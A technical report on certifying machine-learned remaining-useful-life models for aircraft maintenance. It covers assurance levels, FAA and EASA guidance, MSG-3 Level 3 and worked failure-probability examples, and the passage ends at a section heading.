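# Assuring a learned prognostic model to the design assurance levels of airborne functions

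## Background: prognostic models, failure conditions and assurance levels

A prognostic model estimates how long an aircraft part will keep meeting its requirements. Airlines use these estimates to plan repairs, and sometimes to postpone an inspection or replacement that the maintenance schedule would otherwise require. If the estimate is too long, a worn part stays in service. Many recent prognostic models use machine learning. Engineers fit them to records of past parts instead of writing explicit rules for calculating the estimate from sensor readings.

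In civil aviation, a function's assurance level determines how much care its developer must take. The worse the consequences when the function fails or gives a wrong output, the higher the level, on a scale from A, the most demanding, down to E. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both use this scale, which was developed for systems whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Assuring a learned prognostic model to a given level means producing evidence, as strong as that level requires, that its wrong estimates will not create a hazard beyond what the safety assessment allows.

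### Detection, diagnosis and prognosis in a brake

The brakes of a large airliner are a convenient example because they are familiar and wear out in ordinary use. *Remaining Useful Life Prognosis of Aircraft Brakes* (Oikonomou, Eleftheroglou and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a wide-body fleet with a carbon brake in each of each aircraft's eight main wheels. Four electric actuators clamp the brake's carbon discs together to slow the wheel, and the friction gradually thins the carbon. Two wear pins on each brake show a ground engineer how much is left. The engineer checks them at a fixed interval of flight cycles (one cycle is one take-off and landing). This interval is far shorter than the life of the brake, so only a fraction of the inspections lead to a replacement. The aircraft also measures the carbon's thickness from the position of the actuators when they clamp.

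Engineers can use those measurements for detection, diagnosis and prognosis. Detection is noticing that something has changed, for instance that one brake is losing carbon twice as fast as its neighbours. Diagnosis is finding the cause, perhaps an actuator that does not fully release. Prognosis is estimating how many more landings the brake will last. A single system can do more than one of these jobs. *Active and Data-driven Health and Usage Monitoring of Aircraft Brakes* (Mendoza Lopetegui, Papa and Tanelli, 2023) combines anomaly detection with a separate running estimate of remaining life.

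Prognosis is the hardest of the three to check. A mechanic can check a diagnosis today by taking the brake apart, but checking a forecast of 200 more landings means waiting for those landings. If the airline removes the brake early, it never learns whether the forecast was right.

Goebel and Rajamani (2021), in *Policy, Regulations and Standards in Prognostics and Health Management*, describe the older maintenance regimes. Under hard-time maintenance, an airline replaces or repairs a part at a set interval, whatever its condition. Under on-condition maintenance, it inspects the part at a set interval and leaves it in place if it passes. With a prognostic model, the airline can use predictive maintenance, which drops the set interval and acts on a forecast.

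The quantity forecast is the remaining useful life, or RUL. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) has the usual definition: the time from a given moment of operation until the system can no longer perform its functions. If T is the moment when useful life ends and t is now, then

RUL(t) = T − t,

in flight hours, cycles or flights. Much depends on what counts as the end. Oikonomou and colleagues put it at the first moment the thickness reading reaches 0 per cent, and at that reading some carbon is still there as a safety buffer. A brake with an RUL of zero can still stop the aircraft. It has simply used up the wear that its requirements permit.

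Future landings are unknown, so at time t the end of life T is uncertain, and a well-designed model returns a distribution for T. The survival function R(t + τ) is the probability that the part will still be serviceable τ flights after t, given all readings up to t. The mean RUL is the integral of R(t + τ) over τ ≥ 0, and the same curve gives an interval around the mean. Some systems only classify whether a failure will occur within a set horizon, such as three months.

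Early and late predictions have very different consequences. An early prediction is shorter than the true remaining life, so the airline discards usable carbon. A late prediction is longer than the true remaining life and can keep a brake in service past its limit. If the model predicts 40 flights when 12 remain, and the planner books the replacement for flight 30, the aircraft makes 18 flights past that limit.

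### From the sensor to the hangar

The number that a planner sees is the end of a chain, which Rajamani (2025), in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, divides into sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action. (IVHM, integrated vehicle health management, is one of several names for the whole business of monitoring an aircraft's condition.)

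For the brake, sensing and acquisition happen on board. A sensor reads the position of the actuators against the discs, and the aircraft converts that position into a percentage of the original carbon thickness. The aircraft then transmits the percentage to the operator on the ground over ACARS, a data link that airlines have used for short messages since the 1970s. The prognostic model does the analysis. It often runs on the ground, where the histories of the whole fleet are available, and the airline, the manufacturer or a third party may run it. It can also run on the aircraft. Mendoza Lopetegui and colleagues tie theirs to the anti-lock braking algorithm and to signals already present in the brake control unit. In the action stage, a planner usually orders a brake and a mechanic fits it, although Rajamani's scheme also allows for action or a display on board.

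The regulators treat all of this as one function. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, editorial update December 2025), a guidance document for airlines, covers the end-to-end process. The FAA uses the term "root system" for the aircraft system that benefits from the monitoring, which is called the monitored system here. Under the guidance, the manufacturer or other holder of the design approval first classifies the criticality of that system, then sets matching standards for transmission and analysis. The accuracy and integrity of the ground equipment should be equivalent to those of the rest of the chain.

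That last demand is hard to meet because most ground systems consist of commercial off-the-shelf devices, as the FAA acknowledges, and authorities do not typically certify ground-based systems, as Rajamani points out. Industry has tried to address this with *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International. It covers both on-board and on-ground elements, and ties the integrity of both to the possible consequences for the aircraft. Airworthiness credit is permission to rely on health monitoring when deciding that an aircraft is fit to fly or that a maintenance task can change.

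The trained model is therefore one component of the prognostic function, and the function can go wrong even when the model works correctly. Suppose the data link drops out for ten flights and the server keeps using the last brake thickness it received. The model's estimate would be correct for the brake as it was ten flights earlier, so the planner would get a late prediction that overstates the remaining life by ten flights.

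### Thresholds, wear laws and trained models

The simplest way to use the thickness reading requires no forecast. The airline acts when the reading crosses a value fixed in advance, which the FAA calls an alert level. In the FAA's brake example, the design approval holder's alert comes at 2 percent wear remaining, and an airline may choose to remove the brake at 5 percent to avoid extra repair costs. A tester can check such a rule completely with a few readings on either side of the value. However, the rule does not help the airline decide which week to book the hangar.

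A physical wear model does give a date. The usual starting point for friction wear is Archard's equation,

V = k · F · s / H,

where V is the volume of material worn away, F the force pressing the surfaces together, s the distance they slide, H the hardness of the softer surface and k a wear coefficient. Feed in the force and sliding distance of each landing, add up the losses, and the model shows when the carbon reaches its limit. Every symbol has a physical meaning that an engineer can question. The trouble lies in the coefficients. According to *Hybrid As-Operated Digital Twin of an Aircraft Brake* (2026), engineers usually take them from empirical formulas fitted to laboratory data, and the model is then valid only for laboratory conditions. The remedy tried there is a hybrid, which keeps Archard's equation and has a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, supply the unknown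 wear parameters. So far the demonstration uses laboratory data too.

A purely learned model contains no wear equation and is instead trained on complete histories. Oikonomou and colleagues had 56 brake histories and kept 27, because the other 29 were incomplete and had no known end. For each complete history, they counted back from the end to find how many flights remained at each reading. One brake's record starts with a thickness reading of 77.17 per cent and 1,062 flights remaining. After 1,050 flights, the reading was 1.5 per cent, with 12 flights remaining. Each row of the record is therefore an example with two inputs (flights made and thickness left) and one correct answer (flights remaining).

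Training then fits a function to the examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) denotes each example as a pair of an input x and a correct output u, and the model as a function h_θ with parameters θ. Training adjusts θ until the function's outputs are as close as possible to the correct ones. This is supervised learning, and it is offline, meaning that the parameters are fixed before the system enters service and do not change afterwards. One of the three models in the brake study consisted of 200 small neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of twenty neurons. Each network was trained on a different random resample of the data to minimise the mean squared error. The average of the 200 outputs was the estimate, and their spread gave the interval.

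Over eleven test brakes, excluding the first quarter of each life, the network ensemble had a root-mean-square error of about 21 flights, against 26 for Bayesian linear regression and 29 for a more elaborate statistical model. Its intervals were meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but they did so only 83 per cent of the time on average, and 19 per cent for one brake. This is probably partly because the spread among the networks measures how far they disagree with each other and leaves out the randomness of the wear itself. The evidence is also thin, since 24 of the 27 histories came from three aircraft.

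Delseny and colleagues write that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of classical software. Gaps in the records therefore leave gaps in the model. Brakes are an easy case because airlines routinely wear them down to the limit. But airlines don't run engine bearings to destruction to collect sensor data, so run-to-failure records are scarce for many of the parts that matter most to safety.

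### Severity, probability and level

How good such a model has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Aviation classifies these consequences as failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in or around it, whatever combination of faults causes them. The FAA's system safety guidance for large transport aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets out five grades of severity and the probability the FAA will accept for each. The design assurance levels, lettered A to E, come from separate industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the correspondence between severity and Levels A to D. Level E covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

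| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less ("extremely improbable") | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less ("extremely remote") | B |
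| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or significant extra crew workload; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less ("remote") | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slight extra workload | 10⁻³ or less ("probable") | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The probability limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and the FAA will accept a calculated value two or three times the limit for the three most severe grades. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions. A catastrophic condition must meet its probability limit and must also not result from any single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

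"Average probability per flight hour" means the number of times engineers expect a condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the total is 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major condition would occur about 600 times, which is less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous condition would occur about six times across all the aircraft. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic events is 0.06, so there would most likely be none.

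### Failures and mistakes

The last two columns of the table deal with different dangers, failures and errors. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, such as a position sensor breaking. Sensors break at a measurable rate, and engineers can combine such rates, add a second sensor and calculate whether the total stays under the limit. An error is a mistake by a person, and development errors are mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation. If a programmer uses the wrong conversion from actuator position to thickness, the mistake is in every aircraft from the first day. It has no failure rate, and a second computer running the same program will produce the same wrong result at the same moment.

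Developers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA still considers this suitable for simple systems, but a complex or highly integrated system has too many states to test, or states that nobody can list. Developers of these systems instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The assurance level grades how rigorous this work must be, based on the severity of the possible effects. It is meant to limit development errors, while the probability column limits random failures. Level A software therefore comes with a record of the most thorough development work on the scale, but no guarantee of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

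A trained model fits this division awkwardly. Once its parameters are fixed, it will normally return the same estimate for the same readings. If it gives a wrong estimate for an unfamiliar pattern of wear, it does so in every copy and for all eight brakes of an aircraft at once, much as a development error would. But the unfamiliar pattern turns up by chance, so its frequency can be estimated by sampling. Durand and colleagues propose following the development process that the level calls for and also estimating the probability that the learned component fails across its operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The central difficulty in assuring these models is deciding how much of the evidence from the development process can be replaced by the estimated failure probability.

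### Functions, items and the names of the levels

Engineers assign assurance levels first to functions and then to items. A function is something the aircraft or one of its systems does, such as telling the maintenance crew when a brake is due for replacement. Its level depends on the worst failure condition it can contribute to. An item is a piece of software or hardware that helps carry out the function. Once there is an architecture, each item normally receives the level of its function. It can receive a lower one if the architecture prevents an error in that item from causing the failure condition on its own, for example because an independent item would catch the error.

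In Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table for an autonomous aircraft, severity is lower for a narrow function than for the broad function above it. Giving the wrong position for the aircraft is hazardous, hence Level B. Detecting the runway in a camera image is a learned task listed under that function, and failing to do so is only major, hence Level C. Conventional subsystems monitor the model's output and keep it within bounds. A simple threshold on the measured thickness could protect a brake prognosis in the same way, provided that the threshold does not depend on the model.

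"Assurance level" is a general term for what different documents call by different names. The guidelines for aircraft and systems use "development assurance level", with separate versions for functions and items. DO-254, the guidance for electronic hardware, uses "design assurance level", and the software guidance uses "software level". All of them use the letters A to E, and engineers abbreviate both "development assurance level" and "design assurance level" to DAL.

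Three documents carry most of the weight:

- ARP4754B, which SAE issued in December 2023, governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, from the first requirements down to what each item must do.
- ARP4761A, from the same month, governs the safety assessment, in which engineers identify the failure conditions, grade them and show that the design keeps them rare enough.
- DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, governs airborne software, with objectives for planning, coding and testing that become more numerous and stricter as the level rises.

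None of the three guidelines is law. The FAA recognises them as an acceptable way to show compliance, but an applicant may propose another. DO-178C was written for airborne software, so a trained model on an airline's server is outside its scope, even when the model's estimate determines how long a brake stays in service.

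## What a prediction may replace in the maintenance programme

The harm a late prediction can do depends on how far the airline has reduced or dropped its own checks because of the model. In the earlier example, the brake had 12 flights left and the model forecast 40. If engineers still check the wear pins at the usual interval, they will probably find the worn brake in time. If the airline has lengthened the interval, the brake can stay in service past its limit for longer before anyone checks it. If the airline has dropped the check altogether, only the monitoring system that made the mistake can reveal it.

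### From advice to sole source

Most health monitoring in airlines only gives advice. Rajamani writes that the majority of existing functions have no effect on safety and came into use for economic reasons, without much regard to regulation. Under AC 43-218, the FAA's advisory circular on health management for airlines, an operator needs no authorisation for "self-induced" tasks that have no influence on airworthiness. An example would be checking a brake that the model has flagged, in addition to the scheduled checks. An airline can use a trained model for this without showing the FAA any evidence of its accuracy.

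A prediction receives credit when it changes something the approved maintenance programme requires. The FAA calls a monitoring system "certified for credit" when it has design approval to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practice. The change may be as small as a longer interval between inspections. Monitoring may also take over part of a task, with an inspection covering the rest, or replace the task entirely.

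Reliance on monitoring is greatest in what the FAA calls an airworthiness determination, where the monitoring is the only source of information on whether a system is in a condition for safe operation. The circular gives two examples. A mechanic may use the data to confirm that a system works, instead of opening up the aircraft and testing it, or to complete a maintenance step required before a flight with some other item out of order. Both examples concern the aircraft's current condition, whereas an airline that used a remaining-life estimate in the same way would be relying on a claim about the aircraft's condition many flights ahead.

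### How a scheduled task arises

Manufacturers of large aircraft derive most scheduled maintenance tasks with MSG-3, a decision method published by the trade association Airlines for America. Its first version dates from the late 1960s, when the industry needed an affordable way to maintain the Boeing 747. According to Rajamani, a major structural inspection took 66,000 person-hours on the 747, while a similar one took 4 million on the much smaller DC-8. The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), a group of aviation authorities that includes the FAA and EASA, approves changes to MSG-3 through numbered issue papers.

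The analysis starts from the ways a system can fail to do its job. At Level 1, a working group sorts each functional failure by its consequences and by whether the crew would notice it during normal duties. *Step 4* of the user manual for RAM Commander, a reliability-analysis program, lists the five categories: evident safety (5), evident operational (6), evident economic (7), hidden safety (8) and hidden economic (9). At Level 2, the group chooses a task to address the causes of each failure. The task can be lubrication or servicing, a check that a hidden function still works, an inspection or measurement against limits, an overhaul, or disposal at a fixed age. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, the manufacturer has to redesign the system.

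*Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for an effective inspection. The inspection must reliably detect that the part's resistance to failure has dropped, engineers must be able to define a threshold for that drop, and enough time must pass between the first detectable sign and the failure. A prognostic model that replaces the inspection must meet the same conditions. If its prediction comes late, the aircraft keeps flying after the first detectable sign, which leaves the airline less time to act before the failure.

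The manufacturer collects the chosen tasks in a maintenance review board report, and airlines build their own programmes from it. A separate list of airworthiness limitations contains mandatory items, such as replacing life-limited parts. Most scheduled tasks end without a repair, as Meissner and colleagues point out, and this is the economic case for replacing some of them with monitoring.

### Level 3: alternative or hybrid

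Issue Paper 180, from 2018, added a third level to the analysis. If a system can monitor its own health, the working group asks whether the monitoring could deal with the failure causes behind the Level 2 task, now called the classic task. *Digital Twin-based IVHM for Predictive Maintenance* (Norcaro, Cumbo and colleagues) describes three possible outcomes. The group may find the monitoring inadequate and keep the classic task. It may accept the monitoring as an alternative that fully replaces the classic task. Or it may choose a hybrid, in which the monitoring covers only some of the failure causes and a classic task covers the rest. The airline can switch between the Level 2 and Level 3 outcomes, so the classic task remains available as a fallback.

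The order of the questions matters. The meeting notes of the IMRBPB (2023) record Boeing's objection that the logic could force a group to adopt a hybrid that was not worthwhile. For instance, monitoring might cover only the most reliable failure cause, while the most critical one still needed its standard task. Boeing proposed judging effectiveness last, once the group knows whether it has an alternative or a hybrid. Issue Paper 211, on how to determine effectiveness, followed in July 2023 and appears to be the result.

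Meissner and colleagues see a larger gap in Issue Papers 180 and 197, which require the monitoring to be effective but set no performance requirements and give no method for establishing effectiveness. For a trained model, a working group would mainly want to know how large the error in predicted remaining life can be before the model no longer counts as effective.

Issue Paper 197 dealt with a different ambiguity, about who approves the equipment. The original text required certification of the "associated system features", and some parties took this to include equipment on the ground. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) inserted the word "on-aircraft". Airbus and Boeing both wrote that the airline's national authority approves the ground part, and Airbus added that the manufacturer need not take part in developing it. A trained model on an airline's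 server could therefore take over a maintenance task without being examined by the staff who certified the aircraft. The airline and its national authority would have to assess the model, and they may have much less experience of judging such models.

Level 3 probably entered MSG-3 in the 2023 revision, as given in the notes of the IMRBPB (2024). Norcaro and colleagues put it in Revision 2022.1, dated January 2022, but according to the notes of the IMRBPB (2022), the authorities did not vote on including it in the next revision until June of that year. The 2024 notes also confirm that Level 3 applies to aircraft systems and not to structures.

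### From 100 to 500 hours on a chip detector

Rajamani's example of a hybrid comes from engine bearings. As a bearing wears, its surface pits and sheds metal into the oil. Magnetic chip detectors in the oil lines catch some of the metal, and a mechanic inspects them every 100 engine flight hours. The manufacturer then installs an inline monitor that continuously estimates the debris in the oil and raises an alert above a threshold. This monitoring lets the manufacturer extend the inspection interval to 500 hours. The monitor would be a full alternative if the manufacturer removed the inspection altogether.

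As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a damaged bearing sheds detectable metal for 300 hours before it fails, an inspection during that time always finds it, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of damaged bearings.

- With inspections every 100 hours, three of them fall within the 300 hours. The monitor's misses do no harm.
- With inspections every 500 hours, the chance that one falls within the 300 hours is 300/500, or 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases the monitor is on its own, so 0.40 × 0.05 = 2 per cent of damaged bearings reach failure unnoticed.
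- With no inspection, the figure is the full 5 per cent.

With the same error rate, the monitor's errors are harmless in the first arrangement, but in the last the monitor is the only safeguard. The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses damage at random. If it always misses one kind of damage, detecting that damage in any bearing depends on the timing of the inspections.

The monitor in this example only detects damage that has already begun. A prognostic model would convert the trend in debris into hours remaining, perhaps to let the airline keep flying for a while after the first alert. That would be a second credit, which the evidence for the first would not cover.

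Rajamani calls the saving in this case a maintenance credit, because it can be measured against the old interval. If the manufacturer designs the monitor into a new engine from the start, there is no classic task for comparison, and Rajamani uses the term airworthiness credit. SAE now uses "airworthiness credit" for both cases. Meissner, Wicke and Wende state in *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation* that monitoring should detect faults at least as well as the task it replaces. A new design without a classic task lacks this standard for assurance, so the developer and the authority must agree on one.

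### Tasks with a safety effect

Whether a prediction may replace a task that protects safety depends on the route to approval. MSG-3 does not allow it. Issue Paper 197 limits monitoring to "non-safety tasks" and also excludes tasks that cover candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are checks that the safety assessment may need to find hidden failures. The IMRBPB's 2023 notes set the same limit by category, with categories 5 (evident safety) and 8 (hidden safety) outside the scope of Level 3. Helicopter manufacturers had little interest in Level 3 because most of the components they monitor fall into those two categories. The oil-debris hybrid would qualify only if the working group had put the bearing failure in one of the other three categories.

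Norcaro and colleagues describe the limit as one on "non-safety critical systems", which is not quite the same because MSG-3 sorts failures and their tasks, and a single system can have some tasks that protect safety and others that only save money. They also report that airlines want to use monitoring for tasks mandated by an airworthiness directive, an authority's order to correct an unsafe condition. Such tasks are hard to describe as non-safety. According to the same paper, the industry is working with regulators to extend the MSG-3 route to safety-critical systems by 2030.

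AC 43-218 contains no such exclusion. If monitoring fulfils an airworthiness limitation, a certification maintenance requirement or an airworthiness directive, the FAA treats failure of the related system as "Critical" by default. This raises the standard for the whole chain, but an applicant can still try to meet it. The older guidance for helicopters is between the two positions. Meissner and colleagues report that it excludes credit for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

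So Level 3 cannot be used for a safety task, although an applicant could, in principle, seek approval for a specific design directly from the authority. A developer who wants credit for a trained model would be wise to start with a task in an economic or operational category, where a missed failure causes expense and delays.

### How an airline gets authorisation

AC 43-218 is guidance, and an airline may propose another way of complying. Under its procedure, the manufacturer or another design approval holder first obtains approval of the monitoring system for credit, either with the original aircraft or later through a service bulletin or a supplemental type certificate (the approval for a modification). The airline then applies to use the system. The FAA grants permission through operations specification D302, an entry in the document that sets out what an airline is authorised to do.

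The airline must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to rely on the system. Its submission identifies the fleet and describes how the data will be used. It also includes the design approval holder's standards for transmission, security and analysis, along with a method for handling missing data. The airline may hire another company to run the programme, but it remains responsible. Anyone who makes an airworthiness determination from the data needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, so a data scientist without one could not sign for the aircraft's condition based on a model's output.

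An airline with D302 authorisation can also extend an alert level or other limit on which its programme is based, but only for a system certified for credit. Making an alert more cautious, as in the FAA's brake example, is easier.

Monitoring may not substitute for a required inspection item, whatever the evidence. Required inspection items are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if a mechanic does them wrongly, so a second, authorised person must inspect the work. A prediction may help decide when to change a part, but an inspector must still check that the new part is fitted correctly.

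The circular does not distinguish a trained model from any other method of analysis. Meissner and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what the design approval holder must demonstrate. This gap is tolerable for a conventional threshold, because engineers know how to test one, but the applicant and the FAA would have to work out together what the case for a trained model should contain.

### The SAE checklist

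SAE International has tried to put the applicant's side of this work in order with ARP7122, which reduces the design of a monitoring function to a checklist of nine questions. Rajamani divides them into three groups:

- Question 1 is about the justification for using health monitoring at all.
- Questions 2 to 7 are about the design and the measures that limit the effects of a failure. The fourth sets the criteria for success, using metrics for diagnosis and prognosis. For the sixth, the applicant may need the general guidelines for aircraft development and safety assessment, ARP4754B and ARP4761A.
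- Questions 8 and 9 are about documentation, maintenance of the monitoring function and its continued validation in service.

Working from a draft and an earlier SAE document, Meissner and colleagues counted ten steps. In their account, the applicant starts with the criticality of the failure, then defines the monitoring system and works out its effect on the conventional tasks. In one step the applicant compares the automated system with human inspectors, but there is no explanation of how to determine the system's performance.

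ARP7122 has a wider purpose than Level 3. MSG-3 allows monitoring only as a replacement for all or part of a classic task, and ARP7122 was written partly to allow monitoring with no classic backup. But it prescribes no assurance levels for hardware or software, and explicitly does not answer the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to settle that case by case. SAE's documents cannot change maintenance policy by themselves, as EASA's representative told the IMRBPB in 2022. The board must first adopt any change through an issue paper.

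The earlier document is ARP5987, SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*. Its scope is almost the same as ARP7122's, but it covers only engines. SAE issued it in December 2018, revised it in April 2024 and cancelled it in April 2026, about ten months after ARP7122 appeared. Rajamani had expected ARP7122 to replace it. An applicant in late 2026 should use ARP7122, even though the reading list in AC 43-218, updated in December 2025, still includes ARP5987 and omits ARP7122.

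### Approvals so far

The best-documented approvals concern the structure of the Boeing 737. Delta's maintenance division, Delta TechOps, used structural health monitoring, in which sensors fixed to the structure detect damage. It monitored the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that closes the pressurised cabin at the tail, and the places where Wi-Fi antennas are attached to the fuselage. Meissner and colleagues, who include a Delta engineer, add a third case, the shear fittings in the centre section of the wing.

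Each case took a different path. The antenna monitoring became part of the instructions for keeping the installation airworthy, the wing fittings came under a service bulletin, and the bulkhead application had its own accepted means of compliance. None could have used Level 3, which excludes structures. The cases are also evidence that authorities will consider monitoring where damage could affect safety, as it could in a pressure bulkhead. *Technical and Oversight Considerations for Reliable SHM Utilization* (Roach and Lynch-Staunton, 2025) reports several completed certification efforts of this kind and an FAA issue paper on assessing the performance of such systems.

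An older precedent is engine monitoring, where airlines have long used analysis on the ground to meet the conditions for flying twin-engine aircraft far from a diversion airport. SAE mentions this as a case where its process would apply but is unnecessary because of historical practice.

Approvals through Level 3 have come more slowly. In May 2024, EASA's representative on the IMRBPB called the state of applications "very vague". A year later, according to IMRBPB notes (2025), Boeing held approved maintenance review board reports that included health monitoring, but considered it too early to judge how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of 2025 and still described them as a trial. For helicopters, the industry group reported in 2023 that no one had yet applied the board's separate paper on credit with a monitoring system certified for that purpose.

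None of the published accounts of these approvals describes a trained model. This is only limited evidence that none was used, because the technical details of the 737 cases remain undisclosed, according to Meissner and colleagues. Still, the structural systems are designed to detect existing damage, and nothing in the accounts suggests that an authority has accepted a learned estimate of remaining life as grounds for postponing a required task.

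In 2023, Iordanis Tseremoglou of Delft University presented a research tool of this type to the policy board. It was an AI system that scheduled a fleet's maintenance using a probability distribution for each component's remaining life. He built it on simulated data because reliable data on the condition of real components were hard to find.

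## How the safety assessment turns a wrong prediction into an assurance level

Engineers set a function's assurance level early in development, through a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function can fail, trace the effects of each failure on the aircraft and the people on board, and grade the worst outcome on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. All certification starts with this step, according to the FAA presentation *PHM Standards Panel 2012* (Walz, 2012).

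A prognostic function's estimate goes to a maintenance planner, so an error in it affects the aircraft less directly than an altimeter error does. A wrong estimate can hurt someone only if a worn or damaged part stays on the aircraft because of it.

### Four failure modes

| Failure mode | What happens in maintenance | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Late prediction | The planner books the replacement too late | The part may fail in service |
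| Early prediction | The airline removes a sound part | Usually none |
| Lost output | Staff return to the fallback task, if they notice the loss | None if they notice; otherwise the part may fail in service |
| Wrong output that looks valid | The planner acts on a plausible number that belongs to another part or rests on a corrupted reading | The part may fail in service if the number is too high |

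In this table, a late prediction is an error the trained model makes from correct readings. The last row covers faults elsewhere in the chain. For example, if a mechanic swaps two brakes between wheels and the database keeps the old positions, each brake is assigned the other's estimate of remaining life. Both estimates look reasonable, but the more worn brake has the longer one.

In the Airbus paper *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, Gros, Rolland and colleagues treat lost and corrupted data as the main problems for functions of this kind. Software can reject a reading outside the possible range. For a wrong reading inside the range, they ask the designer to work out the possible consequences and any mitigation, which is much harder than rejecting an impossible reading.

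A lost output is harmless if somebody notices it. The FAA expects the airline to identify missing data at the earliest opportunity and, where necessary, send a mechanic to do the classic task. An unnoticed loss can be harmful because the planner sees no alert and assumes the part is healthy.

Early predictions mostly cost money, but they also carry some risk. Every unnecessary removal is a chance to fit something incorrectly, and mechanics who have removed several sound parts in a row may respond more slowly to the next alert.

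### Where the severity comes from

Three of the four rows can end with the part failing in service, so the assessment depends on what that failure does. The most detailed guidance is for helicopters, in EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024). It covers vibration health monitoring, in which sensors on the rotors and gearboxes pick up changes in vibration that precede a mechanical failure. The applicant identifies the kinds of damage to be monitored and grades the final consequence of each one if nobody detects it. The system's safety objectives start from that grade, not from anything about the monitoring equipment. A monitor for a catastrophic mechanical failure starts at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and Level A. If the monitoring earns any credit, EASA expects the applicant to treat its failure as at least minor.

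If the airline has dropped the inspections that used to find cracked gears, a late prediction removes the last protection between the crack and the fracture. The safety assessment therefore gives the late prediction the same severity as the fracture, even though the monitor did not cause the crack. If the inspections are still in place, the severity is lower.

Walz took a milder position in 2012, writing that predictive health management can be "support critical, not flight/safety critical". He suggested that a developer could first introduce a flight-critical system as support critical and promote it after it had matured in service. The two positions are compatible because a function that only gives advice inherits little severity, and it inherits the rest when it is promoted to flight critical.

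Unlike plain detection, a forecast of remaining life can lead an operator to keep flying after damage becomes detectable. EASA defines a prognostic interval as the minimum safe operating time between the point where damage becomes detectable and the point where the helicopter is no longer airworthy. As a general standard for credit, this interval should be at least three times the longest permitted interval between data reviews. Suppose the prognostic interval is 90 hours and the operator reviews the data every 30, which gives three chances to catch the damage. If the operator then flies for 60 of those hours because a model forecasts plenty of life, it uses up two of those chances.

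### A gearbox and a pump

Take a hypothetical gearbox with a gear whose fracture would be catastrophic. Let λ be the rate at which damage begins, per flight hour. Let p be the probability that the prognostic function gives no timely warning of the damage, and c the probability that an independent fallback task catches it anyway. The rate of unannounced failures is then about

λ × p × (1 − c).

With λ = 10⁻⁵, c = 0.9 and a limit of 10⁻⁹, p must not exceed 10⁻³. In 100 million flight hours, damage begins in 1,000 gears, and the limit allows 0.1 fractures. The fallback task finds 900 of the damaged gears. Of the other 100, the prognostic function may miss 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the airline drops the fallback task, c falls to zero and the limit on p becomes ten times smaller, at 10⁻⁴.

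The limit p applies to the whole chain, not only the trained model. Suppose the data link or server fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the airline tests it every 100 hours. A silent failure lasts 50 hours on average until a test reveals it, so the chain is out of action for 10⁻⁵ × 50 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. That is half of p, so the model may miss only about one damaged gear in 2,000.

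Repeated predictions reduce p less than they would if the misses were independent. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of missing the damage at each review, three independent reviews would bring p down to 0.1³ = 10⁻³. The actual p is probably higher, because the same model with the same parameters assesses the same gear each time. If its training data did not include this kind of damage, it will probably miss it at all three reviews.

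Suppose a hydraulic system has two pumps, either of which can supply the pressure needed. The loss of one pump is a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and wear begins in a pump at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Without a fallback task, p may be as high as 0.1 for that pump. With a fallback task that catches 90 per cent of worn pumps, the system meets the limit even at p = 1, when the model never gives a warning. The prognosis would then be worth having only for economic reasons. The allowed p is a thousand times higher than for the gear, although the pump begins to wear ten times as often, because the second pump makes the consequence much milder.

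This example can also go wrong if it assumes that the two pumps fail independently. With no fallback task and p = 0.1, each pump fails unannounced at 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same two-hour flight is (2 × 10⁻⁵)², or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. But both pumps share the same fluid, and the same model monitors both. If dirty fluid wears both at once in a way the model does not detect, and this accounts for only 1 per cent of a pump's unannounced failures, the rate of double failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 500 times the independent figure, and at the limit if losing both pumps is classified as hazardous.

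### Lower levels through independence

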